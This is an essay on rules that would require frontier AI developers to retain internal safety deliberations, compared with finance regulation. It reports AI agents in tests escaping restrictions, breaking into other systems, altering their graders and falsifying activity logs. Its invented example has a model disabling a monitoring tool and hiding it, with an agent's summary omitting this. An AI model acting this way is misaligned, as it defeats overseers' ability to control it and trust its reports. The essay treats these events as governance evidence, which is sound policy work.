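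Anthropic has proposed transparency rules under which developers would keep copies of their safety frameworks for at least five years, but those are finished documents. Its own voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), goes further and includes a plan to collect and keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and have AI search them for problems. These logs would not necessarily include what people said to one another about those activities. Still, a company that intends to log this much would have trouble arguing that keeping its safety messages was impractical.

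### What finished documents leave out

Outsiders who see only a developer's safety framework and its report on a model cannot tell whether staff followed the framework or decided first and wrote the justification afterwards.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, make a similar point about internal auditors, who check a company's controls and report to its board. They argue that auditors can detect a gap between written procedures and actual practice only by looking at evidence of daily work, such as interviews, incident records and internal communications. One of their examples is Equifax, the credit bureau hacked in 2017, which had written risk registers and incident procedures but left known security holes open. An investigator can find an unpatched server by inspecting the computers, but a hurried decision to release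 a model leaves less physical evidence, so the messages about it matter more.

Anthropic has supplied the best evidence so far that internal messages can expose weaknesses in a published safety report. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, the company gave one of its Claude models access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". Claude also disclosed that senior people had argued over whether to raise the company's estimate of the risk. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

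One such review doesn't prove much, because Anthropic chose its own product as the reviewer and the review took 24 minutes. But nobody could have learned of the internal argument from a report that didn't mention it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, but only by presuming that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review but had not.

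Outsiders sometimes try to use published documents to check whether a developer has kept its promises. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, infers from such documents that Anthropic's launch partners had one of its models well before April 7, 2026, and that a duty to publish had therefore already begun. This method can catch a missed deadline, but it can't uncover an objection that someone left out of a report.

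Internal discussions also matter more as tests become less informative. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk from its models automating research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anyone checking such a conclusion would want to know what those employees had been telling one another.

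Kept messages would not reveal a danger that nobody had discussed. In its August report, Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. The company had not considered the platforms the contractors used as a source of risk in its February report, so there may have been no internal discussion of them to keep.

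It helped that the conversations still existed. Anthropic had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, The Next Web reported. The episode also weakens the objection that nobody has time to read large archives.

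### Deletion before anyone complains

Outside finance, a company is allowed to delete its messages until it expects a dispute, but an AI developer may not discover a problem until long after the relevant discussion. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's tests got around their restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. If OpenAI's chats had disappeared after a week, the May discussions would have been gone before anyone knew they were worth saving. Nobody appears to have accused OpenAI of losing those discussions.

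The same problem arises with models that a developer uses only internally. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that these uses get limited outside oversight. They set out what developers should disclose about such uses, including how the developers govern them. When a developer publishes nothing about a decision, its internal messages may be the only account of it.

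Experience in finance suggests that a company's own policy would not be enough to keep these messages. Senior staff at JPMorgan and the British banks were among those who broke the messaging policies. At an AI developer, the executives who approve a release would also be in charge of any policy on keeping messages about it. But JPMorgan also had a legal duty to keep messages, and its managers ignored it for years. A law would probably work better than a policy only if somebody outside the company checked whether it was followed.

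### Staff who raise concerns

Suppose the San Francisco tester who warned that a model had given her too much help with a dangerous virus loses her job three months later and believes the warning was the reason. If her message disappeared after seven days, she has to prove from memory that she gave the warning, and her manager may honestly remember a vaguer remark. A saved message would show what she wrote and when.

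Laws on frontier AI commonly protect whistleblowers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, Khan (2026) considers this protection one of the easiest parts to enact, because Congress could copy finance laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 2024 the Supreme Court made that act easier for employees to use, ruling in a case against UBS that an employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. She must still prove that she made the report.

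Staff at Anthropic can report suspected breaches of its safety policy on an outside platform and attach documents. This preserves evidence if an employee decides to complain while she still has it, but not if she realizes a year later that a deleted chat was important.

A record may also help the tester's manager. The chat might show that he added the filter because of her warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that people can use a record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

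On the other hand, an employer can use an archive to find critics and leakers. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", among other things. That is a reasonable precaution against spies, but it might lead the tester to raise her next concern in person rather than in writing.

### Whether people would write less freely

Staff who know that a lawyer may one day read their messages may write fewer warnings, or word them with the lawyer in mind. This would do more damage at an AI developer than at a bank, where a broker who texts less leaves an examiner with less to read. If a tester at an AI developer keeps a worry to herself, her colleagues are less able to fix the model.

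Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why staff might be less than candid with outside reviewers, including fear of retaliation and the wish to protect their pay. A developer also has a legal reason to discourage frank messages, because proof that it knew of a danger and did nothing can help show negligence.

The best evidence on recording and candor comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed nobody kept a word-for-word record. In the fall of 1993 they learned that transcripts existed going back to 1976. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay. Economists could then compare how members spoke before and after they knew the public would read their words.

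Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan. In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to sort the transcripts by topic and found that newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, came better prepared to discuss the economy but engaged less in the debate over what to do. By the three economists' measure of influence, the better preparation outweighed the loss of debate.

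These findings apply only loosely to AI developers. The Federal Reserve publishes what its members say under their names, while a retention rule could leave most messages unread, so the effect on candor should be smaller. But a tester who warns about a virus may create evidence for a lawsuit, a risk Fed officials don't face when they disagree about interest rates. The overall gain at the Fed is also less reassuring here, because the Fed seems to have lost dissent, which is mainly what someone investigating a release would look for.

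Boeing's experience shows why frank messages are valuable and why people are afraid to write them. In 2016 Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, told a colleague in an instant message that a flight-control system was misbehaving in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The exchange became public after two crashes had killed 346 people. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Investigators could hardly have learned about that conversation from Boeing's certification papers. But the case probably also led some engineers to discuss such problems by phone instead of in writing.

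The best reply to the objection that a retention rule would make staff less candid is that staff at large companies already write with lawsuits in mind. Google taught its employees to do so even though no retention rule covered its chats. A rule for AI developers would therefore add to existing caution, though nobody has measured by how much. Keeping the messages confidential would reduce the harm to candor but not remove it.

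### Conversations that move to calls and corridors

Homewood and colleagues also warn that staff might move sensitive discussions to untraceable channels. The fines in finance don't show how often this happens, because no one has counted the calls bankers made instead of texting.

Developers would probably find it harder than brokers to stop writing things down. A tester's evidence is long transcripts and scores, which are hard to convey by phone. Much of the work also goes through AI agents that take written instructions. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems.

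That reply works for the tester's warning but not for the final decision, because three executives can agree in a corridor to release the model anyway. A duty to write a decision record would cover that conversation, but the executives would be describing their own conduct. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may log a challenge only after the event, so the record shows that someone listened to the challenge but not that it could have changed anything.

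A manager can't slant a running record that a tester keeps before the release as easily as an account he writes himself afterward. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It describes one kind of running record, the hazard log, which other industries use to track the dangers an organization has to deal with.

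Keeping messages and writing decision records would therefore work better together than either alone. The decision record would cover what people settled aloud, and the messages would let an examiner check whether the record was accurate. Even then, executives determined to leave no trace of a conversation could probably manage it, and that part of the objection has no good answer.

### How far the comparison with finance holds

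AI developers work in a very different setting from brokers, as the table shows.

| | Broker-dealers | Frontier developers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| License | Firms must register before doing business | No formal license |
| Routine examiners | SEC and FINRA staff, who need no suspicion of wrongdoing | None with comparable powers |
| Who could be harmed | Mainly customers | Possibly many people who never dealt with the developer |
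| What messages help to check | Trades, which have a price, a time and a customer | Judgments about risk, often with no agreed way to measure it |
| Number of firms | About 3,300 | Roughly five at the very top |

The lack of a license does not prevent a legislature from imposing duties on AI developers. California imposed some in SB 53. The federal government has also begun to act as if it licensed models. In June 2026 it in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay another model, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

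The case for letting an outsider check decisions is, if anything, stronger for AI developers than for brokers, even though brokers handle customers' money. A broker's customer chose the broker and can move her account, while someone who catches a virus made with a model's help had no say in the developer's decisions.

The shortage of examiners is a bigger problem. Messages in a broker's archive help its customers partly because an examiner can come and read them. Khan notes that there is no real pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI yet, and suggests that the government could do the work itself because there are so few leading developers. The government would have to hire many of its experts from the companies they were going to inspect. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that instead required the largest developers, about five companies,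 to hire a licensed private verifier.

Developers may get something like examiners before any law requires them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators could warn but could not stop anything. The researchers also point out that American bank supervision began by agreement. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks and could expel those that failed. Evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to read much of a developer's internal discussion, if the developer had kept it.

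Without examiners, kept messages would mostly be useful after an accident or in a lawsuit, and only to people with the power to demand them. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Casar (2026), a congressman from Texas, asked the company for the logs and complained in September that it had not released them. A rule that only required Anthropic to keep its logs would not have made it release them.

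### An archive as a target

Safety deliberations can describe what a model could help a criminal do and where its safeguards fail, so collecting them in one place for years would create a target for thieves. In May 2025 a hacker broke into TeleMessage, a company that archived messages from Signal and other apps for government agencies and financial firms, and stole the contents of some messages. Many customers buy such services to comply with record-keeping rules, so those rules helped create the archive that was hacked.

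Letting outsiders read the archive adds to the risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions used in other sensitive industries, such as tracking which files each reviewer opens and making reviewers read documents in a secure room.

A longer retention period would give attackers more to find. Supporters of retention can reasonably reply that developers already hold much of this material, at least for a while, and that anyone who can break into a developer's systems would probably rather steal the model than the messages about it. But the risk remains. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into protecting itself from the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it can't yet do so reliably.

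AI systems might also break into the stored messages. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's tests altered the software that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Developers would therefore have to store messages about how to catch a misbehaving model where the model could neither read nor edit them, a problem few banks have faced.

### Punishing the missing message

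The SEC could fine a firm for losing messages without showing that the loss harmed anyone. An AI regulator might do the same, because proving that a chat is missing is much easier than judging whether a model was safe to release. Developers could then spend their effort on archiving software and disciplining employees who text, with little benefit to safety.

The industry's complaint would be stronger here than it was in finance. Brokers' messages help regulators enforce substantive laws, such as those against fraud and market manipulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Under a retention rule alone, a developer could break the rule by losing a chat about a reckless release, even if the release itself was lawful. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposals, arguing that audits and disclosure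 can detect a failure but bind nobody unless the law also provides for consequences.

Supporters of a rule could reply that a regulator often can't prove harm because the messages are gone. If it could act only after proving harm, a developer with something to hide would benefit from deleting the evidence. That is a good argument for some penalty when messages are missing, but not for fines of $125 million regardless of what was lost.

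The messages could also help enforce at least one existing law, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a manager who sincerely believed a dangerous model was safe, and said so in public, might have a defense under that law. The messages could help prove that defense without making the model safer.

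## What a retention rule for safety deliberations would have to specify

The SEC can regulate brokers' messages with a phrase like "business as such" because it licenses the firms, examines them and has applied its rule for decades. A rule for AI developers would have no such history, so its drafters would have to spell out much more. They could borrow many of its provisions from state laws on AI, the European code and the rules on federal agencies' records.

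### Which companies and which decisions

A retention rule could most simply copy SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies above a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, if they earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test is worth adopting because a well-funded developer that keeps its best models for its own use may have little revenue.

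*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions another possible test for identifying the most advanced developers, which is whether a company has, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. This test would stay current as the technology advances, but a company might learn that it qualified only when it saw what its competitors had released. The California Legislature told the state agency that reviews SB 53's definitions to consider whether developers can tell, before they start training, that the law will apply to them. A retention rule needs that advance notice because a company can't keep messages it deleted before it knew the rule applied.

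The rule would also have to list the decisions it covers. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders also review training runs and incidents. The list should include training because thieves can steal a model before its release. But developers run many small experiments, so the rule should cover only runs above the computing threshold.

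Decisions about internal use are the easiest for a retention rule to miss. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its old safety commitments, describes how one officer could, and usually would, let staff temporarily use a new model before the company had finished auditing its behavior. Anthropic said its published risk reports would examine these decisions, but it retired the wider goal in October 2026. One person can make such a decision in a single message, so a rule limited to formal meetings wouldn't cover it. A retention rule should also cover decisions to keep using a model after someone has raised a warning, because people rarely hold a meeting when they decide not to change anything.

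### Whose messages, and on which devices

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include testers, but perhaps not a product manager pushing for a release. Covering everyone would be simpler, but the developer would then have to archive its recruiters' and salespeople's messages too. A reasonable compromise would cover safety staff, everyone who can approve or delay a decision (including board members), and anyone else who writes to them about it. It would also need to cover contractors who test models.

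The duty to keep a message should depend on what the message is about, not on which app carries it, as the SEC decided for e-mail in 1997. Otherwise staff could escape the rule by switching apps. A rule based on content would still let staff use Signal for its encryption, if an archive captured each message before the app's timer deleted it.

Some messages will reach personal phones anyway. The rule could give employees two working days to copy such a message into the archive, so that the employer wouldn't have to search their phones. But an executive who wants to hide a conversation won't copy it. Examiners could check a sample of phones, as the SEC did with the banks, but that is a serious intrusion and probably makes sense only for senior people or after an incident.

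### Keeping what people wrote and writing down why

A duty to keep messages applies only to what people happened to write, so getting them to write down their reasons requires a separate duty. Federal agencies have both duties, because the Federal Records Act requires them to "make and preserve" records of their decisions. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), agencies' policies must ensure that they document substantive decisions reached orally, as well as important board, committee and staff meetings.

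Suppose seven people at a developer approve a release on a call. If the developer has to keep only messages, an examiner will find the invitation, the slides and perhaps a note afterward that the release is going ahead. Earlier messages may show who was worried, but not what persuaded them. If the developer has to write down its reasons, the examiner will learn who made the decision and what reasons they gave, but the account will come only from the people whose view prevailed.

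The written account could be more reliable if the person who decides had to sign it before the release and send it to everyone who took part. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of AI developers' safety frameworks, describes a plan that already required sign-off from the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board. But a signature doesn't show what objections people raised, so the rule could also let each participant add an objection that the signer can't edit.

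The rule would also have to specify which records the duty to keep messages covers. Brundage and colleagues list material that outside auditors might ask for, including approval e-mails, escalation threads, decision logs, board minutes and summaries of calls. A drafter could use that list and add emoji reactions, since a thumbs-up can approve a release. The drafter could also add the full history of shared documents, since an editor can delete a comment.

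### Transcripts and messages between AI agents

Many companies now have AI transcribe and summarize their meetings. SIFMA asked the SEC to exempt these transcripts and summaries, along with everything people type into AI tools and everything the tools produce. It argued that AI inputs and outputs are not communications between natural persons.

For the National Archives, by contrast, an AI-written meeting summary is probably a federal record if staff circulate it or use it as the official account of the meeting, while notes that one employee keeps as a reminder probably are not. This would be a sensible starting point for AI developers, except that they should have to keep each transcript with its summary. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create a later one. A developer following the same rule might delete a transcript as soon as it had a summary, and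 nobody could then check whether the summary had turned "I would not release this" into "some concerns remained".

If the rule covered only transcripts that already exist, cautious executives would turn transcription off. If it made transcription compulsory, they might settle the matter before the meeting, and others might speak less freely. A signed record of the decision is probably the better remedy.

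AI agents cause a larger problem because they now do much of developers' work and pass instructions and results to one another in writing. Under the National Archives' approach, an agent's output usually becomes a record only if an employee saves it and uses it for official business. But the most important output may be one that no employee saw, such as a warning that a second agent dropped from its summary. A rule for developers would therefore have to cover agents' messages whether or not a person had read them.

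No major developer appears to publish how much text its agents produce, so any estimate requires assumptions. The table is for a hypothetical company that has 3,000 staff and 10,000 agents and pays $20 per terabyte a month for storage. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.

| | Staff messages | Agent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed activity | 100 messages per person per day, 250 days a year | 50 tokens per second from each agent, all year |
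| Assumed size | 2 kilobytes per message | 4 bytes per token |
| Volume per year | 75 million messages, or 150 gigabytes | 16 trillion tokens, or 63 terabytes |
| Yearly cost of storing five years' worth | About $180 | About $76,000 |

The estimate counts only new text. Agents reread long conversations each time they act, and a log that recorded every rereading in full could be a hundred times as large. Storing it would cost about $7.6 million a year, which is under 2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties. Building and guarding the archive would add to that cost.

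Reading the logs is much harder than storing them. At 250 words a minute, reading one year of the agents' new text would take nearly 400,000 people working full time. AI could read it for about $16 million, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens.

A developer may want such logs for its own reasons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a January 1, 2027 target for the company's plan to log its critical development work. Anthropic has also begun to sign all its internal token traffic to help check that outputs come from the right model. This has already caught one harmless glitch. Signatures could help an examiner confirm that nobody had altered a stored message, but they might not reveal that one was missing.

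### How long

Developers that sign the European code must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Brokers have to keep messages for only three years, and investment advisers for five. A requirement that New York abandoned would have made developers keep test records until five years after a model was withdrawn. That period could never end for a model whose weights people can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

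The retention period could vary with the kind of record. Ten years seems reasonable for a signed decision, which takes up a few pages, and five for the messages behind it. Developers could delete agents' logs after a year unless they related to a listed decision or an incident. Keeping logs for less than a year would be risky because problems can take many months to surface. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to cover its contractors' exchanges for about eleven months.

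The rule should not cover customers' conversations with a model unless staff copy them into a discussion. The law firm Jones Walker describes a court order that made OpenAI preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. A permanent duty of that kind would greatly reduce users' privacy and provide little evidence about developers' decisions.

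### Who may read the archive

Allowing only a court to open the archive would let staff write more freely and reduce leaks, but nobody might notice for years that messages were missing. Routine reading by examiners would solve that problem but make staff more guarded. As a compromise, examiners could regularly check that the archive was complete, for instance by looking for executives who hardly used the approved apps, but read its contents only after an incident, a credible complaint or a listed decision.

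Developers already let outsiders see some very sensitive text. Gomez and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of two models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditors would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

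To keep managers from searching the archive for critics, a developer could store it in encrypted form while an outside trustee held the key, so that neither could read it alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a similar system, in which customers can hold the encryption keys to their own data while OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. The safeguard would help only once the ordinary copies were deleted, because managers could still search the company's chat system until then.

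Someone would also have to pay the examiners. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one with more access to internal information would cost $1 million or more. According to the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, New York will charge large developers for the cost of the office that administers the law. A retention rule could fund examiners the same way. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside developers, including what the evaluators may see and who funds them.

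### Privileged and hazardous messages

The duty to keep messages should cover legal advice even if examiners may not read it. Otherwise a manager could exclude a message from the archive by copying in a lawyer, and Google's training shows how readily a company might adopt that habit. The developer could list the date, sender and general subject of each message it withheld from examiners, and an independent lawyer could settle disputes. The signed decision record should leave out legal advice, so that the company has no reason to withhold the record.

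Some messages will contain details that could help someone make a weapon. Staff could put those details in a separate, more secure store and refer to them by number in the archive. An examiner could then follow most of an argument about a virus without learning how to make the virus. If the details mattered, one or two specialists could read them on site.

The state should probably let the developer keep the archive of its safety deliberations. SB 53 exempts reports on internal use from public-records requests and restricts access to officials with a specific need to know, but a government copy of the archive would still be a second target for theft.

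### Fault and penalties

Under strict liability, a company breaks the rule whenever a covered message goes missing, no matter how hard it tried to keep the message. The brokers' rule works this way, and SIFMA wants to replace strict liability with a defense for firms that have reasonable policies.

Strict liability suits an AI developer's decision record, because a company can always make sure that one document exists before it releases a model. Messages are harder to control, so a developer that lost some could have a defense if it had put its retention policy into practice and reported the loss promptly. The defense would not apply if the developer's own executives had left their disappearing-message timers on.

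A retention rule would have to define a violation. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and New York's limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are trivial for the largest developers if a violation means one badly documented release. But if each missing message counted as a violation, losing 400 messages could cost a developer $400 million under California's limit. Counting violations by decision seems better than counting them by message.

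A retention rule could also be enforced without fines. The law could deny SB 53's good-faith defense for misleading statements to a developer that had deleted the relevant messages, which would tie the penalty to the harm the deletion did. It could also forbid a release until someone had signed the decision record. From January 1, 2027, New York will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, although that statement mainly identifies the company and its owners. If a release required a signed decision record, executives in a hurry might sign a careless one just before the release.

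### A release argued over two weeks

This example is invented. Larkfield, an AI developer with 3,000 staff, plans to release a model on a Friday. In the two weeks before the release, twelve people argue about it: four testers, three engineers, a product manager, a lawyer, the heads of safety and research, and the chief executive.

- On the first Monday, a tester writes in the company chat that the model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 trials.
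- On Wednesday, an AI agent repeats the test and posts a summary reporting 8 cases in 400 trials. Its log adds that the model twice tried to hide what it had done, but the summary doesn't mention this.
- On Friday, the product manager tells the head of research on Signal, "We lose the Dunmore contract if this slips." The reply is "It won't slip." The messages disappear after a day.
- On the second Monday, the tester comments on a shared risk assessment, "I would not release this yet." The head of safety deletes the comment and changes the word "unresolved" to "limited".
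- On the second Wednesday, seven of them hold a call without a transcript. The tester repeats her objection, and the chief executive decides to release the model with extra monitoring.
- On Thursday, the tester writes to a colleague in the company chat, "He told me to let it go."

At 100 messages a day each, the twelve send about 12,000 messages over the ten working days. Suppose that 400 concern the release. Larkfield might be subject to one of these rules:

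1. Broad rule: keep all communications relating to the developer's business as such.
2. List of subjects: keep written communications about tests for severe risks, safeguards, safety incidents, and whether to train, use or release a model.
3. Signed record: before a release, the person who decides must sign a statement of the evidence, each objection and who made it, and the reasons for going ahead.

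| Rule | Keeps | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | Nearly all 12,000 messages, including the Signal exchange and "He told me to let it go"; probably the shared document | What people said on the call; perhaps the agent's log, if it isn't a "communication" | An archive of 75 million messages a year from all staff, and the greatest loss of privacy |
| List of subjects | About 400 messages; probably the shared document and the agent's log | What people said on the call; probably "He told me to let it go"; perhaps the message about the contract | A smaller archive, but someone has to sort the messages |
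| Signed record | The decision, the tester's objection and the reasons for overruling it | The Signal exchange, the changed wording and the model's attempts to hide its actions | About five hours: two to write it and fifteen minutes for each of the twelve to check it |

The list would save Larkfield less than the table suggests. Software might not be able to tell whether "We lose the Dunmore contract if this slips" is about releasing a model, so a cautious company would archive everything the twelve people wrote. But it could still leave most of its other staff out of the archive.

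The chief executive could honestly sign a record that omitted the model's attempts to hide its actions, because nobody had told her about them. An examiner would need the agent's log to find those attempts, and the signed record for an account of why Larkfield released the model over the tester's objection.

If Larkfield had to follow both the second and third rules, and they expressly covered agnets' logs and documents' edit histories, an examiner could reconstruct most of the argument. The Signal exchange would survive only if an archive captured it or one of the two people copied it before the timer ran out. If neither happened, Larkfield would have broken the rule, but the examiner might never know. The examiner's best chance of finding out would be a stray remark elsewhere, such as a Saturday message in the company chat in which the head of research tells an engineer that the date is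 now fixed.
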